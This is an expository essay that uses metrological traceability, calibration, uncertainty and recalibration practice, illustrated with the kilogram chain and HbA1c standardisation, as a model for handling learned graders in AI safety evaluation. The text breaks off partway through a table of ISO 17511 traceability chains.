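# Metrological traceability and instrument recalibration as a model for AI evaluation tooling

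## Instruments in laboratories and graders in AI evaluation

Metrology is the science of measurement, and much of it involves keeping numbers comparable. Staff in a hospital laboratory, for example, want a cholesterol result from this year to mean the same as one from a different machine five years ago. They therefore relate each result to a shared reference through a documented chain of calibrations, which gives the result metrological traceability, and they check again whenever a machine or a batch of chemicals changes. In AI evaluation, a much younger practice, developers, governments and outside researchers test AI systems and publish the results as numbers, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Increasingly, they use another AI model to grade the responses.

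Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 risky requests, uses a language model to grade the answers, and states in its safety report that 6% were harmful. Some months later the supplier retires the grading model, and the developer moves to its successor. As a check, an engineer runs the stored answers through the new model, which marks 9% of them as harmful. Neither the chatbot nor its answers have changed. If the developer had promised to stay under 8%, whether it kept that promise now depends on which grader's results are accepted.

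Nobody can tell from the two numbers which is closer to the truth. The new grader may catch harm that the old one missed, it may flag fiction and medical questions too readily, or both graders may be wrong. The problem is harder to spot if the engineer never reruns the old answers, because the next report then gives a figure of 9% for a new chatbot, and readers conclude that the new chatbot is more dangerous.

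### From an answer to a safety claim

Evaluation tooling is everything that turns an AI system's behaviour into a score. It starts with a test item, such as a question about which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The evaluators put the item in a prompt, which may add a role for the chatbot or a fictional frame. A program sends the prompt to the chatbot, with settings for the answer's length and randomness. The chatbot returns text, which still has to be scored.

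The grader turns the text into a mark. If a question has one right answer, such as 42, a line of code can check for it. Harm is harder to check for, because a harmful answer can be written in countless ways and a harmless one can also mention something dangerous, such as bleach. People can mostly tell them apart, but reading thousands of answers for every new version of a model is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore use a learned grader, a trained model that scores another system's outputs. Some learned graders are classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples and output a number, often between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as harmful. Others are judge models, which are language models that receive the answer together with a rubric (written instructions on what counts as harmful and how to mark it) and write a verdict.

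Because that verdict is text, the tooling also needs a score parser to extract the label or number. The choice of parser alone can change the score. If the judge writes "mostly safe, with one harmful step", a parser that searches for the word "harmful" will label the answer harmful, while one that takes the first label it recognises will label it safe.

The code counts the marks, divides by 1,000 and gets 6%. Then a person writes a sentence about it. "The judge marked 6% of these answers as harmful" describes the tooling's output. "The model gives harmful answers 6% of the time" is a bigger claim, and "the model is safe enough to release" is bigger still. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Keller, Steed and Bergman describe a milder overstatement, in which people claim that a system can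 reason mathematically when the benchmark measured how accurately it answers maths problems.

Changing any of these parts can change the result. The grader is the hardest to manage because an evaluator cannot inspect a trained network the way one inspects a line of code, and the supplier may replace the grader on a schedule that the evaluator doesn't control.

### Reading, result, error and uncertainty

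Metrologists have long had terms for this kind of problem. Their standard dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which is made up of eight international organisations. The definitions in its third edition, JCGM (2012), are easier to follow with the example of a bowl of flour on a kitchen scale.

The measurand is the quantity that the cook means to measure, here the mass of the flour without the bowl. The scale shows a reading, formally called an indication, of 503 g. According to a note in JCGM's entry *indication*, an indication and the quantity being measured need not be of the same kind. The scale responds to a downward force, and its display converts this to grams. The difference is much greater with a judge model, whose reading is a word such as "harmful", while the measurand is a property of the chatbot.

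A result is more than a reading. It usually consists of a value and an uncertainty: 500 g, give or take 2 g. The cook can get from 503 to 500 because on an earlier day a 500 g weight on the same scale also showed 503. That difference of 3 g is the error, the measured value minus a reference value, and the cook knows it only because of the weight. Nobody has a reference value for the flour. What the cook has instead is uncertainty, which Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, define as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which looks after measurement standards in the United States.)

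If a scale is off by 3 g, averaging ten weighings of the same flour reduces the random error, which is the scatter between readings, but leaves the systematic error of 3 g. Similarly, running a judge model ten times on each answer and averaging the results gives a steadier score but doesn't remove any consistent tendency to flag medical questions. An error bar that reflects only the number of test items leaves this tendency out. Uncertainty as JCGM defines it includes the tendency, because it covers systematic effects, even uncorrected ones.

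Some uncertainty also remains no matter how good the scale is. Flour absorbs moisture from the air, so "the mass of the flour" has no exact value unless the recipe specifies whether the water counts. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty, and a more detailed definition reduces it. For example, a steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so an engineer defines the measurand as the length at 20 °C and corrects measurements made in a warmer workshop.

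This hardly matters for flour, but it may well be the largest part of the uncertainty for "harmful". *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), a position paper, similarly argues that the concepts people want to measure in generative AI are abstract and disputed between and within cultures, so it is hard to know precisely what the instruments measure. Its framework has four levels: the background concept, which is harm in all the senses people give it; the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition; the instrument; and the measurements of single cases. According to the paper, machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. A developer who does this goes from "harm" directly to a rubric with gaps, and two judge models that fill the gaps differently can then produce 6% and 9% without either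 malfunctioning.

### Calibration, adjustment and verification

The cook can do several things with that 500 g weight, and metrologists keep them strictly apart.

Calibration is finding out how an instrument reads. JCGM's definition has two steps. The first establishes how reference values and readings relate, with uncertainties on both, and the second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. A cook calibrating a kitchen scale puts on weights of 100 g, 500 g and 1 kg, writes down readings of 100, 503 and 1,006 g, and from then on subtracts the error from each reading. Calibration produces this record of errors and leaves the scale unchanged.

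Adjustment changes the scale so that it shows 500 when 500 g is on it. According to JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system*, the scale must be calibrated first, to find out how far off it is, and usually again afterwards. The old calibration record describes the scale as it was before the adjustment. People often call adjustment "self-calibration", which JCGM lists as a mistake.

Verification means providing objective evidence that an item meets a stated requirement, and its result is a yes or a no. If the cook has decided beforehand that an error of 5 g either way is acceptable for bread, a reading of 503 g passes, but nobody could tell from the pass alone that they need to subtract 3 g. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, warns that many laboratories have misread "verification" as a way around calibrating a device.

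In AI work, "calibrating the judge" can mean any of these. An engineer who rewrites the rubric until the judge agrees with a set of human labels has adjusted it. An engineer who confirms that it agrees with people on at least 95% of a sample has verified it, which is useful but does not resolve the discrepancy between the 6% and the 9%. Two graders can each match the human labels on 98.5% of the 1,000 answers and still produce those figures if one misses fifteen harmful answers and the other flags fifteen harmless ones. To calibrate the judge, the engineer would have to use answers with trusted labels to estimate how its verdicts relate to those labels, and how uncertain that relation is, and then use the relation to correct the raw percentage. This requires trustworthy labels, and it is a strong assumption that anyone has them.

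Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe a model whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. If a harmfulness classifier is calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

A classifier can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose only 60% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are harmful. It is miscalibrated by the machine-learning standard, but an evaluator who has measured that relation, with its uncertainty, and reads every 0.8 as 60% has calibrated it in the metrologist's sense, and can use it much as the cook uses a scale that reads 3 g heavy. Conversely, a classifier's probabilities may match the frequencies on its makers' own data, but an evaluator with a different mix of questions and no record of that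 test has no calibration to rely on. In machine learning, calibration describes how a model's outputs behave on some set of data, while in metrology it is an operation that someone carried out on a particular day. Here, "calibration" on its own has the metrological meaning.

### Whether a verdict is a measurement at all

A strict reader could object that grading isn't measurement. "Harmful" is a label with no amount, which makes it a nominal property, like the colour of a paint sample or a two-letter country code. JCGM states in a note that measurement does not apply to nominal properties.

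The objection has some force, but metrologists don't agree on it. Possolo and colleagues allow a measurand to be qualitative, such as which nucleobase sits at a given place on a strand of DNA. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which was open for voting from April to July 2026, keeps the old definition of measurement but adds a chapter on assigning labels, which it calls the "examination" of nominal properties. The chapter has entries for examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability, and most of its terms come from clinical laboratory science.

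The 6% is a count expressed as a share. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who counts neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells from a patient. In their view, such a count cannot be traceable to the International System of Units (SI). It needs one standard that defines what a neutrophil is, much as a single preserved specimen fixes the meaning of a species name in zoology, and another for assigning a value to the count. Counting harmful answers among 1,000 is the same kind of task. The two graders in the example agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the standard that defines what to count.

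### Why the comparison is being made now

Much of the pressure comes from measurement institutes such as NIST, which houses CAISI. Keller and colleagues write that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. They say metrology has methods for this, and they cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which puts NIST in charge of the science of measuring AI models.

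Their post sets out 21 open questions under ten headings. Some concern validity: whether a test measures the concept it claims to, whether its results hold outside the test setting, how to build and grade benchmarks, and how to use new instruments. Others concern interpretation: how to state uncertainty (some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars), choose human baselines, compare models, reconcile conflicting benchmarks, and report enough detail for others to judge a claim. The rest are about how to track what AI systems do after release and how to involve the people affected. Only one question mentions learned graders. It is about best practices for the "reliable use and validation of LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). None of the 21 covers what an evaluator should do when the judge is replaced.

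Britain is moving the same way. Its national metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), wants to base AI assurance on metrology and has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, with a launch event on 10 November 2026. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that such institutes have a leading part to play in building confidence in AI. NPL has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers outside these institutes also criticise current evaluation. Voudouris (2026) notes that regulatory frameworks increasingly require assessments of what AI systems can do and tend to do, and calls current evaluation "a collection of conventions rather than a true measurement science".

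People can agree that AI evaluation needs measurement science and still differ on which kind. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* draws on the social sciences. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* treats evaluation as inference about hidden properties of a system, using tools such as item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Even CAISI's list begins with construct validity, a term from psychology. Laboratory metrology has a routine for keeping results comparable when the instrument itself changes, a problem that gets less attention in these traditions.

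That routine was built for balances and blood tests, and it may carry over only partly to learned graders. It looks fairly easy to keep a fixed set of labelled answers and score them again whenever the grader changes. It is much less obvious what could serve as a reference for "harmful", as the 500 g weight does for the scale.

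## Calibration chains and recalibration

A cook who calibrates a kitchen scale with a 500 g weight trusts that the weight is 500 g. Its maker compared it with a more accurate weight, a laboratory compared that weight with an even more accurate one, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. Whether the cook's results have metrological traceability depends largely on the records the maker and laboratories kept of these comparisons.

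### The definition, clause by clause

Under the JCGM's definition, a measurement result has metrological traceability if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference, and every calibration in that chain adds its own share to the uncertainty of the result. Each part of this definition excludes something that people often mistake for traceability.

Only a measurement result can be metrologically traceable. Possolo and colleagues insist that instruments, standards, laboratories and organisations cannot be, and JCTLM's *Questions and answers for enhancing the understanding metrological traceability* (2023), written for medical laboratories, says the same of measurement methods. The distinction matters because a technician can take a freshly calibrated balance, forget to apply the correction on its certificate, and report a mass that nobody can relate to the kilogram.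 For much the same reason, calibration by NIST is not enough to make an instrument's later results traceable. Possolo and colleagues accept the common phrase "traceable to NIST" only as shorthand, because the chain leads to a standard and not to an institution. Usage is looser in practice, even at NIST. Its *Metrological Traceability Through Calibration*, a diagram of how a calibration reaches a company's customers, applies "traceable" to the calibrated units themselves.

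"Traceability" also has an everyday sense, the history of an item, as when a supermarket traces a bag of spinach to a farm. A laboratory can know this kind of history for a weight, including who made it and everyone who has owned it, without knowing its mass. JCGM recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever the two senses could be confused.

The reference may be a unit's definition as laboratories put it into practice, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard. The laboratory has to state when it used the reference, because references change too.

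Each calibration in the chain has to supply a value and an uncertainty to the next one, so a certificate that states only "passed" breaks the chain. A laboratory also can't fill a gap with a quality-control sample. Many medical laboratories regularly measure a sample of known concentration, and a good result suggests that their equipment still works as before. JCTLM accepts such samples for checking that traceability has lasted, but not as a basis for claiming it. Possolo and colleagues similarly count agreement with a certified material as only one of the requirements for traceability.

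The chain is often a network. An engineer who measures the length of a steel rod may also have to measure the temperature, pressure and humidity of the air, and each of those results that matters needs its own chain. Possolo and colleagues propose that a result matters if changing it would alter the digits that the laboratory reports, either in the value or in its uncertainty.

The final clause sets no upper limit on uncertainty. A bathroom scale accurate to within 2 kg can give a traceable result, but a nurse shouldn't use it to weigh a baby when calculating a dose. NIST's policy, which Possolo and colleagues reproduce, warns that traceability alone does not make a result fit for its purpose. JCGM adds that traceability doesn't rule out mistakes either.

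Under the same policy, the provider of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must assess that claim. Except in a few official programmes and collaborations, NIST doesn't certify the traceability of other organisations' results, because most of the steps happen on the claimant's premises, where NIST has no control over them.

### What NIST asks for at each link

Possolo and colleagues list six things that have to be in place for every link. Suppose a company owns a very good 1 kg weight, its reference, and uses it to calibrate the 1 kg weight that one of its technicians carries around. For that link the company needs:

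1. a clearly defined property that it has measured, in this case the mass of the technician's weight;
2. a complete description of the measuring system, including the balance on which it compares the two weights;
3. a result, with a value and a documented evaluation of the uncertainty, such as 1 kg + 1.3 mg, give or take 0.4 mg;
4. a complete specification of the references that it used when it last calibrated the system;
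5. a programme for establishing what state the measuring system was in at all the times that matter to the claim;
6. a similar programme for the reference, covering the time of that last calibration.

Certificates on file may be enough for the first four. The last two require continuing work, which Possolo and colleagues call a measurement assurance programme. This can be as simple as weighing the same check weight every week and plotting the readings on a chart. How elaborate the programme needs to be depends on how small an uncertainty the company claims, and the users of the results decide what is adequate for them.

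The same authors give a checklist for sending a standard away for calibration. Before the company ships its reference weight, it measures the weight repeatedly and charts the results. The reference laboratory inspects the weight for damage, calibrates it against a suitable standard and returns it with a report. The company then measures it again exactly as before, still using the weight's old value rather than the new one in the report. Suppose a courier chips 2 mg off the weight on the way back. If nothing else on the chart has changed, the chart shows a step of 2 mg. If the company had already switched to the new value, the step would also include the difference between the old and new values, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

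The company adopts the new value and marks the change on its chart only after this check. Later, to claim traceability for a particular measurement, it checks the weight just before and just after that measurement. If both checks are good, the weight was probably also fine in between.

### From the Planck constant to a shop balance

Mass has one of the best-documented calibration chains. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in France. According to Possolo and colleagues, BIPM used the cylinder only once every 50 years and so had trouble keeping even its own working standards traceable to it.

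In 2019 metrologists redefined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Laboratories can't weigh an object directly against a constant, so they have to realise the definition by experiment. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Others use the X-ray crystal density method, in which they work out the number of atoms in a silicon sphere.

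These experiments don't agree well enough for each country to rely on its own, so laboratories have taken their kilogram from a shared consensus value since 2021, as BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) shows how a task group arrived at the latest one. The group took the plain average of the last three international comparisons, which had put the old cylinder at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) below 1 kg, and got 14.9 µg below. The previous consensus value, from 2023, was 7 µg below, and the rules let the group limit any one change to 5 µg to keep the reference stable. The group applied that limit, so since 1 March 2026 the old cylinder has had an assigned mass of 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

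So a committee chose even the value at the top of this chain, partly for continuity. The limit reduced the change by 3 µg, which is small compared with the stated uncertainty, and the committee published its reasoning.

BIPM then passes the value on to national institutes. During 2025 it calibrated five platinum-iridium prototypes and eighteen stainless-steel standards for thirteen of these institutes, still using the 2023 value. When the new value took effect, each institute had to lower the mass it assigns to its national prototype by 5 µg, although the prototype itself had not changed. Certificates from February and March 2026 may therefore refer to slightly different kilograms. To show which value a certificate uses, NIST suggests that mass laboratories include a traceability statement giving the consensus value, its uncertainty and its starting date.

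The next links are commercial. A company sends its reference weight to NIST, gets it back with a report, and uses it to calibrate the working weights that its technicians take to customers. A technician visits a cheese shop, puts a 1 kg weight on the balance and reads 1,002 g. The technician records the 2 g error with its uncertainty or, more likely, adjusts the balance and calibrates it again. Either way, someone with the right records can now trace the measured mass of a cheese through the technician's weight, the company's reference, NIST's standards and the consensus value to the Planck constant.

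Chains like this may become shorter. Possolo and colleagues point out that before 2019, a laboratory could reach masses far below 1 kg only through many successive comparisons, each of which added uncertainty. A Kibble balance can realise small masses directly, in a laboratory or on a factory floor. According to BIPM's guide, laboratories will also eventually be able to take the kilogram straight from independent experiments, without a consensus value.

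### Combining the uncertainties

To combine the contributions from several links, a laboratory first expresses each as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. It can estimate some statistically, for example by weighing the same object ten times and calculating the scatter. For others it relies on a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. Metrologists call these Type A and Type B evaluations, and they combine the resulting uncertainties in the same way.

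If the contributions are independent, their squares add up:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Suppose the uncertainty of the technician's weight has three contributions. The consensus value contributes 0.02 mg (BIPM's 20 µg), the steps from there to the company's reference weight contribute 0.05 mg, and the comparison of the reference with the technician's weight contributes 0.20 mg. The last two figures are invented. The squares are 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.0400, which add up to 0.0429, and the square root is 0.207, which rounds to 0.21 mg. Plain addition would give 0.27 mg, which is too large because independent errors partly cancel more often than they all have the same sign.

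Laboratories usually report a wider interval by multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, most often 2. Here that gives 0.41 mg (twice 0.207 mg). If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the true mass lies within 0.41 mg of the stated value about 95% of the time.

Because the uncertainties are squared before they are added, the largest one dominates the total. Halving the 0.02 mg at the top of the chain leaves the total at 0.21 mg, while halving the 0.20 mg at the bottom reduces it to 0.11 mg. A company that wants better weights should therefore improve its own comparison before it pays for a better certificate. These differences don't matter to the cheese shop if its balance displays whole grams, because rounding alone then has a standard uncertainty of about 290 mg, more than a thousand times that of the technician's weight.

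The simple formula fails when contributions share a source of error. The full version for a sum of three inputs has extra terms:

u² = u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + 2u₁₂ + 2u₁₃ + 2u₂₃

Here u₁₂ is the covariance of the first two inputs, a measure of how far their errors move together. It equals r × u₁ × u₂, where r is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the extra terms vanish. A laboratory needs them whenever its inputs are correlated, as a note in ILAC and OIML's *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022) reminds its readers. (This is the Spanish version of a guide to recalibration intervals by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Organization of Legal Metrology.)

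For example, a laboratory calibrates two 500 g weights against the same reference, whose uncertainty is 0.05 mg, and then uses them together as 1 kg. Any error in the reference affects both weights equally, so if all other errors are ignored, r is 1. The simple formula gives an uncertainty of 0.07 mg, while the full one gives the correct 0.10 mg. In the formula for a difference, the covariance term has a minus sign, because subtraction cancels shared error. A driver who weighs a lorry full and then empty on a weighbridge that always reads 20 kg too high still gets the right mass for the load.

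These formulas are exact for sums and differences. When the result is a nonlinear function of its inputs, the usual rule is an approximation that may need extra terms. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a JCGM working group found a significant inconsistency in how the standard guide on uncertainty handles such cases, and began circulating the final version of an amendment in December 2025.

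The minutes also record that JCGM's two working groups couldn't agree on whether to redefine uncertainty. The proposed definition is doubt about the measurand's value, the sense that Possolo and colleagues use. The older one is a parameter that describes the spread of the values people attribute to the measurand. In July 2025 the groups put the question to a webinar with about 900 participants. About 450 answered, and two-thirds of them favoured the new wording, but half also wanted more justification for it. The draft of the next vocabulary keeps the older definition, though the 0.21 mg would be the same under either.

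### Why a calibration goes out of date

A calibration and its uncertainty describe an instrument as it was on the day it was calibrated. AASHTO re:source, a US organisation that assesses construction-materials laboratories, calls them "just a snapshot in time" in its training slides. The slides also quote NCSL International, an association of measurement laboratories, on "uncertainty growth", the gradual loss of knowledge about an instrument that begins as soon as it is calibrated. A balance kept in a locked cupboard for two years may read exactly as it did before, but its owner has less and less reason to be sure that it does.

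Many instruments change over time as springs fatigue, electronic parts age, and bearings wear. Even a steel weight gathers grease and loses metal through scratches. Metrologists call this gradual change instrumental drift if it comes from the instrument itself. If a balance reads differently because the room is warmer, and the laboratory knows this, the change is due to an outside influence that the laboratory can correct for. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) notes that measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use, and says that a calibration programme is incomplete without a way to decide how often to recalibrate. Recalibration shows when the uncertainty has grown and keeps the errors within bounds.

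### Setting and revising the interval

ILAC and OIML say no single recalibration practice is best for every case. Frequent recalibration costs money and takes instruments out of use, while long gaps make unreliable results more likely. They want people with relevant technical competence to choose the first interval by estimating how long the instrument will probably stay within its limits. Their guide lists fourteen factors, including the uncertainty the laboratory needs, the manufacturer's advice, signs of wear, how hard people use the instrument, vibration, transport, staff training and legal requirements.

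After that, the laboratory should use the instrument's own record to set the interval. New equipment needs more frequent calibration at first, to reveal any trend. ILAC and OIML advise against fixed intervals unless a normative document, such as a standard or a specified method, prescribes one. Metanorma's *A.8 Measuring instruments*, guidance for businesses that pack goods, is one such document. It recommends calibration at least every 12 months, except for glass measures and simple length measures such as tapes.

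There are five main ways to revise an interval. The ratings in the table are those of ILAC and OIML.

| Method | What prompts the next calibration | Reliability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | A date, which moves later after a good result and earlier after a poor one | Medium | Low |
| Control chart | A date calculated from the scatter and drift of past calibrations | High | High |
| Time in use | A set number of hours of operation | Medium | Medium |
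| In-service check, or "black box" | A failed quick check with a portable device | High | Low |
| Other statistical methods | A date calculated from the records of one instrument or a group | Medium | High |

With the staircase method, a laboratory might extend a balance's calibration interval from 12 months to 15 if its error is under 4 mg, against a limit of 5 mg, and shorten it to 9 months otherwise. This needs little administration, but the interval can become very long after a run of good results. ILAC and OIML warn against this because the laboratory may have to withdraw many reported results if the next calibration gives a bad result.

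Scheduling recalibration by hours of operation suits equipment that wears out through use, such as thermocouples at extreme temperatures or standard lamps, but not equipment that also drifts in storage.

The quick check does well on both counts, and it keeps the instrument available because a full calibration takes place only when the check fails. However, the instrument may have a fault in something the device doesn't test, and the device itself may drift, so the device needs its own recalibration interval.

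### Intermediate checks, repairs, and readings before and after

However often a laboratory recalibrates an instrument, ILAC and OIML expect it to make intermediate checks, which are shorter tests between calibrations. For a balance, the laboratory might weigh the same check weight once a month and compare the reading with limits it set beforehand. A pass suggests that the last calibration still holds, but the check is only a verification and doesn't replace a calibration.

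A failed check, or any adjustment or repair, ends the calibration interval early. A balance with a new load sensor, for example, is in effect a different instrument. A fall, an overload or a move to another building is also good reason to check the balance at once and to recalibrate it if there is any doubt.

When an instrument needs adjusting, careful laboratories record its readings twice. The "as found" readings, taken before anyone cleans, repairs or adjusts the instrument, are used to judge the laboratory's past results. The "as left" readings, taken when the instrument is ready to go back into service, are used to correct future results. If a technician adjusts a balance and records only the final readings, the certificate will show good performance, but the laboratory will have lost the evidence of how the balance performed in the previous months.

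### Looking back after a failure

When a laboratory finds an instrument out of tolerance, it examines the results it has issued since the last good check, because repairing the instrument does not correct them. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires laboratories to take such an instrument out of service and examine the effect of the fault. ILAC and OIML also state that one purpose of calibration is to find out whether anything has changed that casts doubt on recent results.

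For example, a hypothetical laboratory uses a balance whose error may not exceed 5 mg to weigh gold bars that must weigh at least 100 g.

- On 14 January 2026 a calibration shows that the balance reads 1 mg too high at 100 g. From then on, the laboratory subtracts 1 mg from every reading.
- On 4 February, 4 March and 1 April staff put a 100 g check weight on it and find errors of 1, 2 and 2 mg. All three checks are good.
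- On 6 May the error is 9 mg. A second check weight gives the same figure, so the fault probably lies in the balance and not in the first weight. The laboratory records the 9 mg and stops using the balance.
- On 8 May a technician adjusts the balance and calibrates it again, leaving an error of 0.5 mg.

The last good check was on 1 April, so the laboratory pulls the records of the 120 bars it has weighed since then. It has been subtracting 1 mg, so the reported masses could be up to 8 mg too high. That assumes the error was never larger than on the day the laboratory found it, which is plausible for slow drift but less so for a loose connection.

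Three of the bars had failed, and they still fail because their true mass can only be the same or lower. (The example ignores random errors of a milligram or so.) Of the 117 that passed, 111 were more than 8 mg above the minimum and would have passed anyway. The other six are in doubt, so the laboratory recalls them, weighs them on another balance, and finds that two are too light. It issues corrected reports for the six and tells its other customers that the masses on their certificates may be up to 8 mg too high, since some may have paid by weight.

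The monthly checks take a few minutes each, and they limited the laboratory's review to five weeks of results. Without them, it might not have noticed the fault until its next annual calibration in January 2027, when it would have had a year's worth of bars to trace.

The search is longer if the fault lies higher in the chain. Suppose the company that services balances discovers that its reference weight has lost 3 mg since its last good check. It has to work out which technicians' weights it calibrated against the reference in that time, which balances the technicians then calibrated with those weights, and which customers need to know. The cheese shop can ignore the 3 mg because its balance displays whole grams, but the gold laboratory may have to review its records again.

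## Reference standards, and what could serve as one for AI behaviour

A laboratory that traces a fault up its calibration chain eventually reaches a reference it cannot calibrate against anything higher, so it needs some other reason to rely on that reference. The reference should be stable, or its changes should at least be detectable. Other laboratories should be able to buy, borrow or reproduce it, and its values should be relevant to what people want to know. References for mass and for blood tests meet these requirements to very different degrees, and none of the obvious candidates for AI behaviour meets all of them.

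### What can end a chain

Since 2019 the traceability chain for mass has ended at the Planck constant, which, unlike the metal cylinder it replaced, can't wear out or gather dirt. Around 1990 BIPM compared the cylinder with its official copies and found that most had become heavier relative to it, typically by about 50 µg over a century. The copies may have gained mass or the cylinder may have lost some, but nobody could tell which, because the cylinder was exactly 1 kg by definition, whatever happened to it.

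Chemists more often rely on a certified reference material, such as a vial of blood serum with a known concentration of vitamin D. According to Possolo and colleagues, NIST certifies a value only if it believes, among other things, that the material is homogeneous (every sample above a stated size has the same value) and will remain stable for a stated period in proper storage, so the certificate has an expiry date. NIST also sometimes revises certificates. In 2019, for example, it reissued a 1999 certificate for a type of cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

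Even a stable reference material can stop covering the cases that matter. *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* (Wise, Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) lists NIST's vitamin D serums. NIST released the first in 2009 and replaced it in 2012. It added a serum with a high vitamin D concentration in 2017, and has since developed one with a concentration close to deficiency and a set from pregnant women, whose blood contains more of a protein that can interfere with some tests.

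For other quantities, the reference is a procedure. An enzyme's activity is the speed at which it drives a chemical reaction, which depends on the temperature and the other chemicals present, so two laboratories working at different temperatures are measuring different quantities. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) therefore treats the reference procedure as part of the definition of the quantity being measured. The procedure must specify the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation closely enough for any qualified laboratory to reproduce it.

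Some reference standards rest on little more than agreement. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. To place a new mineral, a geologist scratches it against specimens of the ten reference minerals, and the result is traceable to that collection. The numbers give only an order, so the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. For many vaccines, hormones and antibodies, the World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a reference preparation and assigns it a number of International Units by agreement. When stocks run low, laboratories measure a new batch against the old one. The unit depends on the physical preparation, so nobody could recreate it from its written description if every vial were lost.

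### The diabetes test with several right answers

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the red protein in blood cells, with glucose attached at a particular place. The share of haemoglobin in this form reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two to three months, so doctors use it to monitor diabetes. *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* notes that early tests could not separate true HbA1c from some other substances. Their results were therefore too high.

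These tests were still useful. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large North American study, used one to link HbA1c levels to complications of diabetes, and doctors based treatment goals on its figures. The US National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) then certified commercial tests whose results matched the trial's. In effect, the traceability chain ended at the trial's own method. Doctors could relate a patient's result of 7% to outcomes in the trial, even though part of that 7% wasn't HbA1c. Japan and Sweden had their own reference methods, which gave different numbers.

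According to NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*, the IFCC set up a working group in 1995 to build a proper reference. The group first defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly bound to the first amino acid of one or both of its beta chains. It then had pure HbA1c and pure glucose-free haemoglobin isolated and mixed to make calibrators. It also developed two reference methods, which the IFCC approved in 2001. In both, an enzyme cuts the protein into fragments, and the laboratory measures what proportion of the end fragments carry glucose.

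Results on the new scale were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than on the American scale across the whole range. Blood that read 7.0% on the American scale read about 6.6% on the Japanese scale, 6.1% on the Swedish and 5.3% on the new one. A doctor used to American figures would think a result of 5.3% came from a healthy person.

In 2007 the IFCC recommended new units for its own scale, millimoles per mole, in which the same blood reads 53, so that nobody could mistake one scale for the other. By measuring samples with both systems, the networks had also worked out a conversion:

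NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

For a reading of 53, this gives 4.848 + 2.152 = 7.0%. American laboratories could keep the percentages doctors knew how to interpret, and those percentages became traceable to a well-defined substance.

The conversion could go out of date, so the IFCC's network laboratories run two comparisons a year. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* covers twelve of these comparisons, with 105 sets of results. The laboratories measured fresh calibrators alongside stored ones to see whether the stored ones had changed, and ran unknown samples through both the new and the older methods to see whether the conversion still held. *Establishment and international comparison of reference methods for glycated hemoglobin* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a proportional bias of between −0.9% and 2.1% for a Beijing laboratory that took part from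 2018 to 2024. The new reference has also reached ordinary hospitals. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked at six analysers from five manufacturers, all of which traced HbA1c to the IFCC method.

### When nothing higher exists

HbA1c was a fortunate case because chemists could isolate it. They can't isolate the substances that many other blood tests measure. ISO 17511:2020, the international standard on traceability for medical tests, allows for this by setting out six kinds of traceability chain, which Theodorsson describes.

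| Chain | What stands at the top | Traceable to the SI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pure reference material and a reference procedure | Yes |
| 2 | A reference procedure that defines the measurand, as for enzyme activity | Yes |
| 3 | A reference procedure that works only with a particular calibrator, often because it detects just part of a molecule, as for HbA1c | Yes |
| 4 | An international calibrator with a value set by agreement | No |
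| 5 | An international protocol for bringing different tests into line | No |
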